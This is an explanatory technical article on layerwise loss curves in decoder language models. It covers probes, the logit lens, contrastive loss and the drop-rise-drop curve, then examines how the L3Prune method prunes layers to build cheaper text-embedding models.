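# Layerwise loss curves in decoder language models: why intermediate layers can yield usable representations before the final layer

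## What it means to measure loss at every layer

A decoder language model, such as GPT-2, Llama, Mistral or Qwen, is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and turns the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token. Each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Researchers can calculate the loss from any layer's vectors as though the model ended there. A layerwise loss curve plots this loss against depth.

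Layerwise loss often doesn't improve steadily with depth, even though every layer adds computation. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (D K, Fischer and Biemann, 2024) describes a well-known case in which the loss drops, rises and drops again. That loss measures how well a layer's vectors serve to compare whole texts, not how well they predict the next token. "The loss at layer 12" is therefore meaningful only if we know which vectors were used, how they were turned into a score, and which loss was calculated.

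### From text to hidden states

The model begins by looking up a fixed vector for each token, the token's embedding. In the largest GPT-2, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist takes apart in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, the vocabulary has 50,257 entries and each vector has 1,600 numbers. Every layer then computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + f^{(\ell)}(x^{(\ell)})$$

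Here $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $x^{(\ell)}$ is the token's hidden state after $\ell$ layers, and $f^{(\ell)}$ is the update that the next layer computes. The last hidden state is therefore the embedding plus the sum of all the updates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and notes that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

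The update has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it takes a weighted average of vectors derived from the hidden states of that token and the ones before it, then adds the result to that token's hidden state. The second, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. The update to a token's hidden state therefore also depends on the hidden states of earlier tokens, though the short form of the equation doesn't show this.

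Attention in a decoder is causal, meaning a token receives information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the consequence with two sentences that begin "She loves summer". One goes on to say that she dislikes the heat, and the other that she loves the warm evenings. The hidden states of the three shared words are identical in both sentences at every layer, so only the hidden states of later tokens can reflect the difference.

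After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8.

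Ordinary training minimizes this loss only at the last layer. It traces the error back through the whole stack and adjusts the earlier layers' weights too, but only to improve the final prediction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) observes that in image classifiers, too, anything simple methods can read from an intermediate layer is a by-product. *SOLO* (2026) describes such an intermediate state as one that "was never trained to be read".

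Some recent models use hyper-connections, a newer family of designs that keeps several parallel streams for each token and has each layer work on a learned mixture of them. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such design, though it describes the residual equation as still the backbone of modern language models. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two large open models built on a variant of hyper-connections. In such models, "the hidden state after layer 20" is several vectors, and whoever draws the loss curve has to decide how to combine them.

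Some models are also trained to predict the next token before the final layer. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) uses the LayerSkip version of Llama 3.2 1B as a comparison, which had extra training with next-token losses at shallow layers. The method in *Telescopic Language Models* (2026) picks a random depth at every training step and applies the next-token loss there as well as at full depth. A good score halfway up one of these models is partly a direct result of this training, so it is weak evidence about ordinary models.

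### How to score a layer

The procedure is the same for any loss. Researchers run the model once on each text and save the hidden states after every layer. For each layer, they choose which hidden states to score, combine them into one vector if the task needs one, and apply a readout, which is any method that turns hidden states into a score. They then average the loss over many texts and plot it by layer. To compare models of different sizes, they often plot the loss against relative depth, so that layer 8 of 32 sits at 25%.

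The first family of curves plots a contrastive loss, which treats each layer as a machine for comparing texts. Since texts differ in length, someone first has to reduce each text's hidden states to a single vector, its text embedding. This step is pooling. The plain options are to average all the tokens or to take the last one. Averaging gives full weight to early tokens that have received nothing from the rest of the sentence, as with "She loves summer". The last token has at least had access to everything before it, but Springer and colleagues argue that its hidden state can depend too heavily on whatever words happen to stand near the end. Muennighoff (2022), in *SGPT*, proposed a compromise, an average in which a token's weight grows with its position:

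$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{S} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1+2+\dots+S}$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$ and $S$ the number of tokens. In a text of four tokens the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. D K and colleagues pool this way at every layer.

The loss then asks whether a text's embedding lies closer to that of a matching text, say a question and the passage that answers it, than to those of non-matching ones. *GRACE* (2025) gives the usual form:

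$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(q,\,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(q,\,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_{d^-} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(q,\,d^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the query, $d^+$ is the embedding of the matching text, and each $d^-$ is the embedding of a non-matching text. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity affects the loss. With a temperature of 0.05 and a single non-matching text, similarities of 0.8 for the match and 0.6 for the other text give a loss of about 0.02. If the similarities are 0.80 and 0.79, the order is still right but the loss is about 0.60, not far below the 0.69 that equal similarities would give. The loss therefore depends on how widely a layer spreads its embeddings as well as on whether it ranks the texts correctly, and a layer whose embeddings all point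 in nearly the same direction will have a high loss.

Next-token loss makes up the second family. No pooling takes place, because every token has its own next token to predict. The readout is the model's own final normalisation and unembedding, applied to a layer for which nobody trained them (the "logit lens"), or the same two steps after a linear or affine map that researchers have trained for that layer (the "tuned lens" is one version). Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the two as

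$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{LayerNorm}[A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell]\,W_U$$

with $W_U$ the unembedding and $A_\ell$, $b_\ell$ the trained map. The last layer has a home advantage in the first version, since training fitted it and the unembedding to each other.

For the third family, researchers choose a property with known labels, such as a word's part of speech or a review's sentiment, and train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on each layer's hidden states. Alain and Bengio define the probe as $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state. The model stays frozen while $W$ and $b$ are trained. The curve usually shows accuracy on examples that the probe did not see in training, so higher is better.

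| Curve | What goes in | Readout | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | one pooled vector per text | cosine similarity, with nothing to train | lower |
| Next-token loss | each token's hidden state | the model's unembedding, alone or after a map trained for that layer | lower |
| Probe accuracy | a token's hidden state or a pooled vector | a linear classifier trained for that layer | higher |

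The three loss curves can take different shapes in the same model. Suppose a layer applied the same rotation to every hidden state. The residual equation allows this, because the update can be the rotated vector minus the original. The rotation would preserve all angles between vectors, so the contrastive loss would not change. A new probe trained on the rotated states would find the rotated boundary and score as before. But the unembedding would give nonsense at that layer, and would continue to do so until some later layer rotated everything back. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist uses this case to ask why the unembedding works on intermediate layers at all. Part of the answer offered there is that a network of the form $x + f(x)$ tends to keep the same coordinates from one layer to the next unless there is some reason to switch.

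Suppose a layer added one large constant vector to every hidden state. The embeddings would all point in nearly the same direction and their similarities would approach 1, so the contrastive loss curve would have a bump at that layer. The probe's loss would not change, because its constant term $b$ can cancel the shift exactly.

### Information that is present and information that is accessible

It is tempting to read a falling loss as a sign that the model has gained information about the text, and a rising loss as a sign that it has lost some. The first reading runs into a theorem. The data-processing inequality concerns mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another when there is no limit on the effort spent working it out. If the model computes $B$ from $A$ alone, then for any property $Y$ of the text

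$$I(B;Y) \le I(A;Y)$$

A decoder computes each layer's full set of hidden states from the previous layer's full set and the model's weights. The weights are the same for every text, so no layer can add information about the input, even when scores improve from one layer to the next.

Layers also discard little information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard decoder, two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token of the last layer. "Almost surely" means that the exceptions form a set of weights that random initialisation and gradient descent reach with probability zero. Because the model computes that last hidden state from the full set of hidden states at any earlier layer, the full sets must differ too. The proof assumes smooth components and exact arithmetic, and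 the difference between two hidden states could be tiny. Still, if mutual information could be measured for the full set of hidden states, its curve against depth would be flat, so the rises and falls in real curves must have another cause.

They come from how easily a particular readout gets at the information. Take six points in the plane. Class A consists of (−2, 4.5), (0, 0.5) and (2, 4.5), and class B of (−2, 3.5), (0, −0.5) and (2, 3.5). Each A point lies just above the parabola $y = x^2$ and each B point just below it. No straight line separates the classes, and the best one gets five points out of six. Now apply a layer that leaves the first coordinate alone and subtracts its square from the second:

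$$(x,\,y) \;\to\; (x,\,y) + (0,\,-x^2)$$

All the A points now have height 0.5 and all the B points −0.5, so the horizontal axis separates them perfectly. The layer has the form of the residual equation, and it is reversible because adding $x^2$ back recovers every original point. If the next layer does add $x^2$ back, the best line again classifies only five of the six points correctly. A linear probe's accuracy would then be 83%, 100% and 83% across the three depths, peaking in the middle even though all three contain the same information about the points.

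Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this distinction precise. Their example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power one can decrypt it, so by Shannon's measure it contains everything the plain text does, but a reader without that power learns nothing from it, and decryption creates information that this reader can use. To measure such information they first fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readouts, for instance all linear classifiers. They then take the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach when it predicts $Y$ from $X$:

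$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X)$$

The term $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the best loss achievable without seeing $X$, so it is the same at every layer. Subtracting a well-trained linear probe's loss from it at each layer gives a curve of the information that linear classifiers can reach. Xu and colleagues call this information "usable". "Accessible" is the safer word for language models, because the model's later layers may not use the information that a probe can reach. Finding out whether they do takes a different kind of experiment.

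Enlarging the family of readouts can lower the best loss but never raise it. At the extreme, where $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the new measure becomes ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds again. In the example of the six points, a readout that could fit parabolas would score 100% at all three depths, and the peak would vanish. A very powerful readout does computation that the layers might have done, so simple readouts give more informative curves, though a bad score from a simple readout never shows that the information is missing.

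The inequality covers the full set of hidden states, but most curves score only a single token's hidden state or a pooled vector, and either can gain information about the text from one layer to the next. A single token's state gains it through attention to earlier tokens. A pooled vector can gain it because the model computes layer 13 from the separate hidden states at layer 12, which can hold information that was lost when they were averaged. If a contrastive loss improves with depth, the curve alone therefore does not show whether information already in the pooled vector has become easier to reach or the vector now contains more of it.

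## The drop-rise-drop curve in four decoder models

D K and colleagues wanted to make text-embedding models cheaper to run. They suspected that a decoder forms a good embedding of a text well before its last layer, in which case anyone who needs only embeddings could remove the later layers. As a first check, they treated every layer's output in four unmodified decoders as an embedding and plotted its contrastive loss. Their paper came out in October 2024, and they presented a revised version at a workshop in Albuquerque in May 2025.

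### Four models and 1,280 examples

D K and colleagues chose Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B and Microsoft's Phi3-4B because they were popular. All four are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them first to predict text and then to follow requests. By the paper's count, they have between 3.7 and 7.5 billion parameters. Qwen2-7B has 28 layers and the others have 32.

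D K and colleagues drew 1,280 examples at random from a public collection of about 1.5 million. Springer and colleagues had assembled the collection to reproduce the public part of the data used for E5, a family of embedding models. Each example, or tuple, contains a query, a text that matches it, and a "hard negative", which is a text that looks relevant but doesn't match.

The definition of a match depends on which dataset a tuple comes from. A match may be a passage that answers a web search, a Quora question that rephrases another, or a sentence that follows from another sentence. In one dataset of factual claims, the matching document can support or refute the claim. A layer with a low loss is therefore good at finding texts that are relevant to each other, even if they don't have the same meaning. Part of the collection is in Chinese and other languages.

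At each layer, D K and colleagues pooled the hidden states with Muennighoff's position-weighted average, calculated the loss for each tuple, and took the mean. They report that the mean settles quickly as tuples are added and that 1,280 are enough. This is plausible, because even if the losses of single tuples had a standard deviation of 2, which would be large on a plot whose axis runs from 1 to 4, the mean of 1,280 would have a standard error of only about 0.06. Two neighbouring layers could differ by less than that, so the rough position of a low point is more reliable than its exact layer number.

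The choice of pooling is based on earlier comparisons. In *LLM2Vec*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of pooling on 15 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a set of retrieval, classification, clustering and similarity tasks. Before any embedding training, the same release of Mistral-7B scored 22.1 with the last token's hidden state, 43.0 with a plain average and 44.0 with the weighted average. For LLaMA-2-7B, the scores were 33.2, 45.8 and 47.9. These scores make the weighted average a sensible default, but they describe the models' final output, and a different pooling might be best at layer 8.

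### The loss and what can raise it

D K and colleagues used the contrastive loss in the form already given. The non-matching texts for each query include its hard negative and "in-batch negatives", which are texts that belong to other queries in the same batch. The paper cites two earlier papers for the formula. The one by BehnamGhader and colleagues gives only the fraction, without the minus sign and the logarithm. That must be a slip, because minimising the fraction would push matching texts apart.

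The loss values depend on the number of non-matching texts, $n$. A layer that gave every text the same similarity would have a loss of $\log(1+n)$. D K and colleagues used batches of 64 when they later trained models. If they used the same size for the curve, and every tuple's hard negative served all the queries in its batch, each query had 127 non-matching texts and such a layer would have a loss of about 4.85. A loss of 4 would be only slightly better. A loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the right text out of 128, far better than chance.

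The loss also depends on which texts share a batch. In training, Springer and colleagues filled each batch from a single dataset so that the wrong answers at least resembled the right one in format. D K and colleagues describe their 1,280 tuples only as a random sample, so their batches may mix datasets. In a mixed batch, many wrong texts are easy to reject, because a layer can rule out an English passage for a Chinese question without representing what either is about. Some of the early fall in the loss could come from these easy cases.

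A high loss is also ambiguous, since narrow gaps between similarities raise it even when the ranking is right. Take a temperature of 0.05 and a query with three candidate texts. In one layer the match has a similarity of 0.90 to the query and the other two texts have 0.80 and 0.70. The loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-0.10/0.05} + e^{-0.20/0.05}\right) = \log(1 + 0.135 + 0.018) \approx 0.14$$

In another layer the similarities are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The ranking is the same, but the gaps are ten times smaller:

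$$\log\left(1 + e^{-0.01/0.05} + e^{-0.02/0.05}\right) = \log(1 + 0.819 + 0.670) \approx 0.91$$

The loss is more than six times as high, although a search engine built on either layer would return the same text first.

A direction shared by all texts, like the constant vector in the earlier example, can produce exactly this change. Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and that some layer adds the same vector to all of them, of length 3 and at right angles to each. The product of any two embeddings grows by 9 and the square of each length grows from 1 to 10, so a similarity of $s$ becomes

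$$\frac{s + 9}{10}$$

This turns 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 into 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, which has the same effect on the loss as raising the temperature tenfold. So a rise in the curve may mean that a layer's embeddings are worse at matching texts that belong together, or only that they have all acquired a large common part. One possible source of this common part is very large vectors at the BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token placed before a text, which a later section discusses. Two simple checks can tell these cases apart: subtracting the layer's average embedding from each text's embedding before taking similarities, and plotting how often the match comes first, which depends only on the ranking. D K and colleagues report neither for the curve.

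They also give no temperature, in the 2024 version or the revised one. The value of 0.05 in the example is an illustration, though a realistic one. Muennighoff multiplied similarities by 20, which is the same as dividing by 0.05, while Springer and colleagues used 0.02. The choice affects more than the height of the curve. Compare two imaginary layers, with a single non-matching text per query:

| Layer | Loss at temperature 0.05 | Loss at temperature 0.02 |
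|---|---|---|
| A: the match is ahead by 0.01 on every query | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| B: the match is ahead by 0.20 on nine queries in ten and behind by 0.20 on the tenth | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Layer B has the lower loss at a temperature of 0.05, and layer A has the lower loss at 0.02. At a low temperature, the loss severely penalizes confident mistakes, and at a higher one it penalizes narrow margins. Recomputing a real curve at another temperature could therefore move its low points, even with the same model and texts.

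### The shape and the two low points

With those cautions, the four curves look alike. D K and colleagues describe an initial drop to around layers 5 to 10, a rise around layer 15, and a slower drop to layers 22 to 25. The loss then rises again towards the last layer. They call this the "drop-rise-drop curve", which leaves out the final rise. That rise matters most for the original idea because it means the last layer is not the best one by this measure in any of the four models.

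D K and colleagues marked two low points on each curve:

| Model | Layers | Low point in the first half | Low point in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 32 | layer 5 (16% of the depth) | layer 25 (78%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | layer 8 (25%) | layer 22 (69%) |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | layer 10 (36%) | layer 25 (89%) |
| Phi3-4B | 32 | layer 8 (25%) | layer 25 (78%) |

They found these points by taking the layer with the lowest loss on each side of the midpoint. Any curve has two such points, so finding them proves little by itself. For instance, if the loss fell steadily through a 32-layer model, the points would be the last layer of each half.

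But none of the eight points lies at the edge of its half, which is enough to establish the shape. In LLaMA-3-8B, layer 5 has the lowest loss in the first half, so the loss must be higher at layers 6 to 16. Layer 25 has the lowest loss in the second half, so the loss must be higher at layers 17 to 24 and at layers 26 to 32. The curve must therefore rise and fall between layers 5 and 25, then rise again after layer 25. The same reasoning works for the other three models. We can't tell from the layer numbers how high the hump is.

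D K and colleagues call the curve "consistent across model sizes and families". This is fair for its shape, and a 2026 study described later found a similar valley. But the positions of the low points vary more between models. The first comes at 16% of the depth in LLaMA-3-8B and at 36% in Qwen2-7B. The second comes ten layers before the end in Mistral-7B but only three before the end in Qwen2-7B. Finding the best layer of a fifth model by this measure would therefore require drawing its curve, rather than using a fixed fraction of the depth. The four models also cover a narrow range of sizes, since the largest has only about twice as many parameters as the smallest. In the revised version, D K and colleagues add that their results may not hold for models with more than 8 billion parameters.

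Layers 8 and 22, the low points of the curve, have a lower contrastive loss than the final layer, but their embeddings may still be far from good by practical standards, judging by the final layer's performance. BehnamGhader and colleagues tested Mistral-7B before any contrastive training, using weighted-average pooling, on the full English benchmark of 56 datasets. It averaged 42.5 overall and only 10.4 on the retrieval tasks, which resemble most of the data behind the curve. After 1,000 steps of contrastive training, the same model with the same pooling averaged 63.2 overall and 54.8 on retrieval.

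### Do early layers represent and late layers predict?

D K and colleagues explain the curve by suggesting that the early layers are "generally focused on representation", while the final layers turn that representation into a probability distribution for the next token. They caution in the revised version that the way representations evolve is "not well understood". Their pruning method doesn't depend on this explanation, since it needs only the positions of the curve's low points.

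This interpretation fits the end of the curve. Only the last layer's output has to suit the unembedding, and predicting the next word is a different task from comparing texts. For example, "The capital of France is" and "Paris is the capital of" are about the same fact, so a good text embedding would place them close together. But the likely next word is "Paris" for the first and "France" for the second, so a layer that prepares for the prediction may move the hidden states of their last tokens apart. It may also bring together unrelated texts that have the same likely next word.

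With average pooling, the prediction is less clear. If each token's final hidden state mostly encodes the next word, the average over a whole text encodes something like a list of its words, shifted by one place. Such a list still carries a good deal of information about the subject, and the lists for two texts on the same subject would share many entries. The loss might rise towards the last layers for the reason D K and colleagues give, but it's hard to predict by how much.

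The middle of the curve is a bigger problem for the division-of-labour explanation. If early layers build a representation and late layers convert it into a prediction, the contrastive loss should fall and then rise only once. The actual curves have two valleys, because the embeddings get worse around layer 15, well before the final layers, and then improve until layer 22 or 25. The middle layers might do a third kind of work, or the embeddings might share a direction that appears in the early middle of the network and later fades. In the second case, the model might represent the texts just as well at layer 15 as at layer 8, and the rise in loss would come from the way cosine similarity and temperature turn vectors into a loss.

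The experiment can't distinguish between these accounts because it applies a single readout to unmodified models. The most direct check on the authors' interpretation would be to measure next-token loss at the same layers. If the final layers convert a representation into a prediction, that loss should fall sharply where the contrastive loss climbs. D K and colleagues didn't plot it.

Testing other kinds of pooling would help explain the hump. An average can get worse because a few tokens come to dominate it, even if the hidden states of the other tokens keep improving. If the hump shrank under last-token pooling, the averaging would be a likely cause. Muennighoff made a similar comparison in 2022, plotting last-token, plain-average and weighted-average pooling layer by layer, though for much smaller GPT models and with a benchmark score instead of a loss.

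All four models had been instruction-tuned, and D K and colleagues drew no curves for the base models, which have only learned to predict text. We therefore can't tell from the curves whether the two valleys come from next-token training or from what developers did afterwards. Mistral-7B may also have been trained differently from the other models. BehnamGhader and colleagues let tokens in several models receive information from later tokens, without training the models further. This changed the hidden states at almost every layer of LLaMA-2-7B but left them nearly the same throughout Mistral-7B. The researchers speculate that Mistral-7B's developers had trained it partly with two-way attention. If they're right, the drop-rise-drop shape appears despite a considerable difference in training, which is evidence that it is general.

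Finally, D K and colleagues drew the curve without removing, altering or replacing any layer. The high contrastive loss at layer 15 shows that its pooled hidden states make poor embeddings under this readout, but the second valley could still depend on what that layer computes. If so, removing layer 15 would make the embeddings at layer 25 worse.

D K and colleagues expected contrastive training to change the curve's shape considerably, and saw little reason to believe that a layer's initial loss would match the performance of a model cut at that layer and then trained. They treated the two low points as promising places to cut, and then tested them.

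## Cutting models at the two low points

D K and colleagues used the two low points to design a pruning method called L3Prune, short for LLM Layerwise Loss Pruning. Pruning deletes parts of a trained network so that it needs less compute to run. L3Prune keeps the layers up to one of the low points, deletes the later ones and briefly trains what remains. The scores of the resulting models let us check whether the low points are good places to cut.

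### Deleting deep layers from a language model

The idea came from a study of question answering. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2025; preprint 2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues investigated how many layers a decoder can lose before it fails. They reasoned from the residual equation that if a layer's update is small compared with the hidden state it is added to, deleting the layer barely changes the next layer's input. Deleting an early layer should do more harm than deleting a late one, because the error passes through more layers afterwards.

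To find a block of $n$ layers that changes little, they measured the angular distance between the hidden state that enters the block and the one that leaves it:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_T^{(\ell)}\cdot x_T^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x_T^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x_T^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the text's last token. The distance is 0 for two vectors in the same direction and 0.5 for two at right angles, and a cosine of 0.95 gives about 0.10. They averaged this distance over many texts, deleted the block with the smallest average, and joined the layers on either side of the gap. Then they "healed" the model with a little more next-token training on ordinary web text.

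Gromov and colleagues removed layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, stayed almost flat as they removed more layers, then fell suddenly to the level of guessing. This happened when they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models.

The blocks that changed the hidden state least were mostly deep in the network, but blocks that included the final layer changed it about as much as any. Gromov and colleagues therefore also tried a simpler rule of deleting the deepest layers but always keeping the last one. Models cut this way did badly before healing, but afterwards they did nearly as well as the models cut by angular distance. They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch at the cut and doesn't teach the model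 anything new.

### How L3Prune works

D K and colleagues went further and deleted the final layer too. They made a "large" variant of each model that ends at the low point in the second half of the loss curve, and a "small" variant that ends at the low point in the first half.

When Gromov and colleagues removed a block of layers, the layers after the gap received inputs they had not received in training. L3Prune leaves no gap, so every remaining layer receives exactly the input it had in the full model. Before training, the cut model's contrastive loss is therefore the value already on the curve, apart from any effect of the model's final normalisation. The embedding training only has to make the hidden states better suited to averaging and comparison. D K and colleagues suggest that this training also serves as healing, but their cut creates no mismatch between layers to repair.

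They trained each model for 1,000 steps with the contrastive loss, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ that it adapts and adds a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. Only $A$ and $B$ change in training. The rank $r$ was 16, so the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix.

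Each model was trained on 64,000 examples, 64 per step. This was about 4% of the collection that also supplied the examples for the curve. Training on a single A100 graphics processor took 33 minutes to 1 hour 14 minutes for the small variants and 1 hour 40 minutes to 3 hours for the large ones.

### Scores after training

D K and colleagues tested the models on the same 15 MTEB tasks that BehnamGhader and colleagues used to compare pooling methods. There are three tasks each for retrieval, clustering, classification and sentence similarity, two for reranking, and one for detecting duplicate questions. The last column compares each variant with the uncut model after the same training.

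| Model and variant | Layers kept | Parameters kept | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, large | 25 of 32 | 5.90 billion (78%) | 63.5 | −1.5 |
| Mistral-7B, large | 22 of 32 | 4.92 billion (69%) | 63.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, large | 25 of 28 | 6.35 billion (89%) | 64.5 | +0.3 |
| Phi3-4B, large | 25 of 32 | 2.91 billion (78%) | 61.7 | −0.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, small | 5 of 32 | 1.18 billion (16%) | 58.1 | −6.9 |
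| Mistral-7B, small | 8 of 32 | 1.79 billion (25%) | 59.0 | −4.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, small | 10 of 28 | 2.54 billion (36%) | 60.9 | −3.3 |
| Phi3-4B, small | 8 of 32 | 0.93 billion (25%) | 55.5 | −6.3 |

The average change is −0.35 for the large variants and −5.2 for the small ones, though the averages in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table. Three of the four large variants score very close to their uncut models. D K and colleagues report one score for each model and don't show how much scores vary across repeated training runs, so Qwen2-7B's gain of 0.3 is weak evidence that its last three layers do any harm.

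The small variants compare less well with models designed for embeddings. BGE and E5, two encoders (models in which every token can receive information from the whole text), scored 61.6 and 61.3 on the same tasks with only 0.36 billion parameters. All four small variants scored lower, though three of them beat a third encoder, GTE, which scored 57.1. D K and colleagues accept that an encoder is the better choice when memory is limited, but they argue that training one takes a lot of compute. The first stage for E5 alone took 64 graphics processors two days.

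The result for light cuts also holds in a system with a longer training procedure. *GigaEmbeddings* (2025) removed the last 9 of 36 layers from its Russian-language embedding model, and the score on a Russian version of MTEB fell from 69.3 to 69.1.

### Did the curve predict good places to cut?

Good scores at the low points don't show that those points are special, because other cuts might do just as well. D K and colleagues also trained models with 10% to 90% of the layers removed, in steps of 10%, which allows a comparison.

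They argue that the second low point is close to optimal in three of the four models. Removing 30% of Mistral-7B leaves 22 layers, removing 10% of Qwen2-7B leaves 25, and removing 20% of Phi3-4B leaves 25. These layer counts match the models' low points exactly, and the cuts barely reduced performance. When the cut was deepened to 30%, Phi3-4B lost 0.5 points and Qwen2-7B's performance fell distinctly. A fixed rule of removing 30% would therefore have suited Mistral-7B but not Qwen2-7B.

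Finding where to cut a model by trial and error requires training and testing a model at every candidate depth. D K and colleagues estimate that all their experiments took about 200 hours of processor time. Drawing the loss curve takes one pass over 1,280 examples and less than 17 GB of memory.

But models that end on the hump don't do badly after training, so a layer's loss before training doesn't predict its score afterward. LLaMA-3-8B with half its layers removed ends at layer 16, close to the high point of the loss curve before training. After training, it scored 63.1. The chosen cut at layer 25, which keeps nine more layers and starts from a much lower loss, scored 63.5.

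Qwen2-7B shows the same pattern. Its score dropped when 30% of the layers were removed, then stayed at about 61.5 until 60% were gone. Those cuts leave between 19 and 11 layers, a range that includes the hump around layer 15, but the score did not dip there.

In both models, cutting at the first low point also gave a lower score than cutting one layer later, even though the low point had the lower starting loss. Removing 80% of LLaMA-3-8B leaves six layers, and that model scored 59.7, compared with 58.1 for the five-layer small variant, cut at the low point. In Qwen2-7B, a cut at layer 11 scored 61.5, compared with 60.9 for the cut at the low point, layer 10.

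The number of parameters left after the cut predicted scores better than the fraction of layers kept. The two measures are nearly equivalent within a single model, so they can only be usefully compared across models. Sorting the eight variants in the table by parameters also sorts them by score, from Phi3-4B's small variant (0.93 billion, 55.5) to Qwen2-7B's large one (6.35 billion, 64.5). Sorting by the fraction kept gives a different order, because LLaMA-3-8B's small variant keeps 16% of its parameters but scores higher than Phi3-4B's small variant, which keeps 25%.

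The rule isn't exact, since the uncut Mistral-7B has about 7.1 billion parameters and scores only 63.2. But half of LLaMA-3-8B, with 3.77 billion parameters, beat the uncut Phi3-4B, with 3.73 billion, by more than a point. D K and colleagues conclude that cutting a strong model may be better than training a small one to fit the same budget. They saw a serious decline only below roughly 2 billion parameters.

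None of this contradicts D K and colleagues, who offered the low points only as starting points for pruning, not as forecasts of the final score. The second low point works as a starting point because it takes little compute to find and gives a first guess at a depth beyond which more layers add little to an embedding. The evidence for using the first low point as a starting point is much weaker.

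In the sweep, training on 64,000 examples was enough to remove most of the extra loss at the hump. This fits the earlier suggestion that a direction common to all texts raises the loss there without destroying useful information. However, the training could change all sixteen remaining layers, so layer 16 may hold information after training that it didn't hold before.

### Later work on removing layers

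Later studies of language models mostly support simply removing layers from the end, provided that some training follows. In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared seven ways of choosing which quarter of a model's layers to delete, including at random, by the size of the weights, and by how much next-token loss rises when a layer is missing. They trained each pruned model with LoRA, then averaged its accuracy over eight multiple-choice tests. Deleting the last quarter gave the highest accuracy in three of four models and was a close second in the fourth. In Llama-3.1-8B it gave 52.7%, against 48.0% for the best alternative and 63.0% for the uncut model.

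Lu and colleagues remove the final layer, which Gromov and colleagues thought one should never drop. Lu and colleagues also found that retraining the unembedding and the last three remaining layers repaired the model better than LoRA, which makes the two findings easier to reconcile. If the final layer mainly fits the hidden state to the unembedding, one can either keep that layer or retrain the unembedding to suit an earlier one. An embedding model has no unembedding, so it needs neither. In the published version of their paper, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that their recipe also beats existing methods by 4 to 10% on a model with 70 billion parameters.

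The choice of layers seems to matter mainly for heavy cuts. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a new selection method did about as well as cosine similarity after a 25% cut and healing, but consistently better after a 50% cut. L3Prune's large variants lose at most 31% of their parameters, which is another reason to be cautious in interpreting their good scores.

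Deep layers seem harder to remove without damage when later layers still depend on their output. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) tested layer deletion on three MTEB tasks with five models, four of them built for embeddings. The experiments protected the first three and last three layers and deleted some of the rest. Deleting the deepest unprotected layers often hurt performance more than deleting layers at random. A likely reason is that the protected final layers then received unfamiliar inputs. L3Prune avoids this problem by deleting every layer after the cut.

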